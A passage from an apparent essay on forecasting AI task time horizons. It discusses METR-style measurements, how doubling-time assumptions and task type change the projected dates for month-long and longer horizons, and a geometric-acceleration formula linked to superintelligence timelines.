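The type of task matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's suite. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a 240-hour horizon on the easy-to-check ones, already past the one-month target. Naam estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks. That is 9.3 doublings short of a month, which would take 3.3 years at 131 days per doubling.

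Very long horizons are hard to define. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects require collaboration. Reasonable people could choose different tasks to represent a month or a year of work and get quite different trends.

The predicted date for reaching a target can be less sensitive to measurement errors when the target is defined by comparison with humans. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines a model's horizon as the point where its success curve crosses that of METR's human testers. If well-paid experts would do about twice as well as those testers on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 falls to 35.9 minutes, but the predicted date for matching humans moves only from early to late 2026. When the curves are almost parallel, the crossing point is very sensitive to corrections, but models need little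 further progress to make up for them.

### Changing the shape of the trend

If each doubling takes a fixed fraction q of the time the previous one took, and the next one takes D days, the time needed for N doublings is

D × (1 − q^N) / (1 − q)

With D = 131 days and q = 0.9, the one-month target is 1.2 years away instead of 1.4. The 125-year target moves much more, from 5.1 years away to 2.8, as distant dates also do in the Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data. With q = 0.95 it is 3.7 years away, so a difference of 0.05 in q changes this date by about 0.9 years.

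When q is below 1, the total time approaches a limit of D / (1 − q) as the target requires more doublings. For q = 0.9, the limit is 3.6 years. Forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development can therefore put very different milestones close together. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration METR found compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This conclusion depends on the acceleration compounding, because a constant twofold speed-up would only halve the remaining time.
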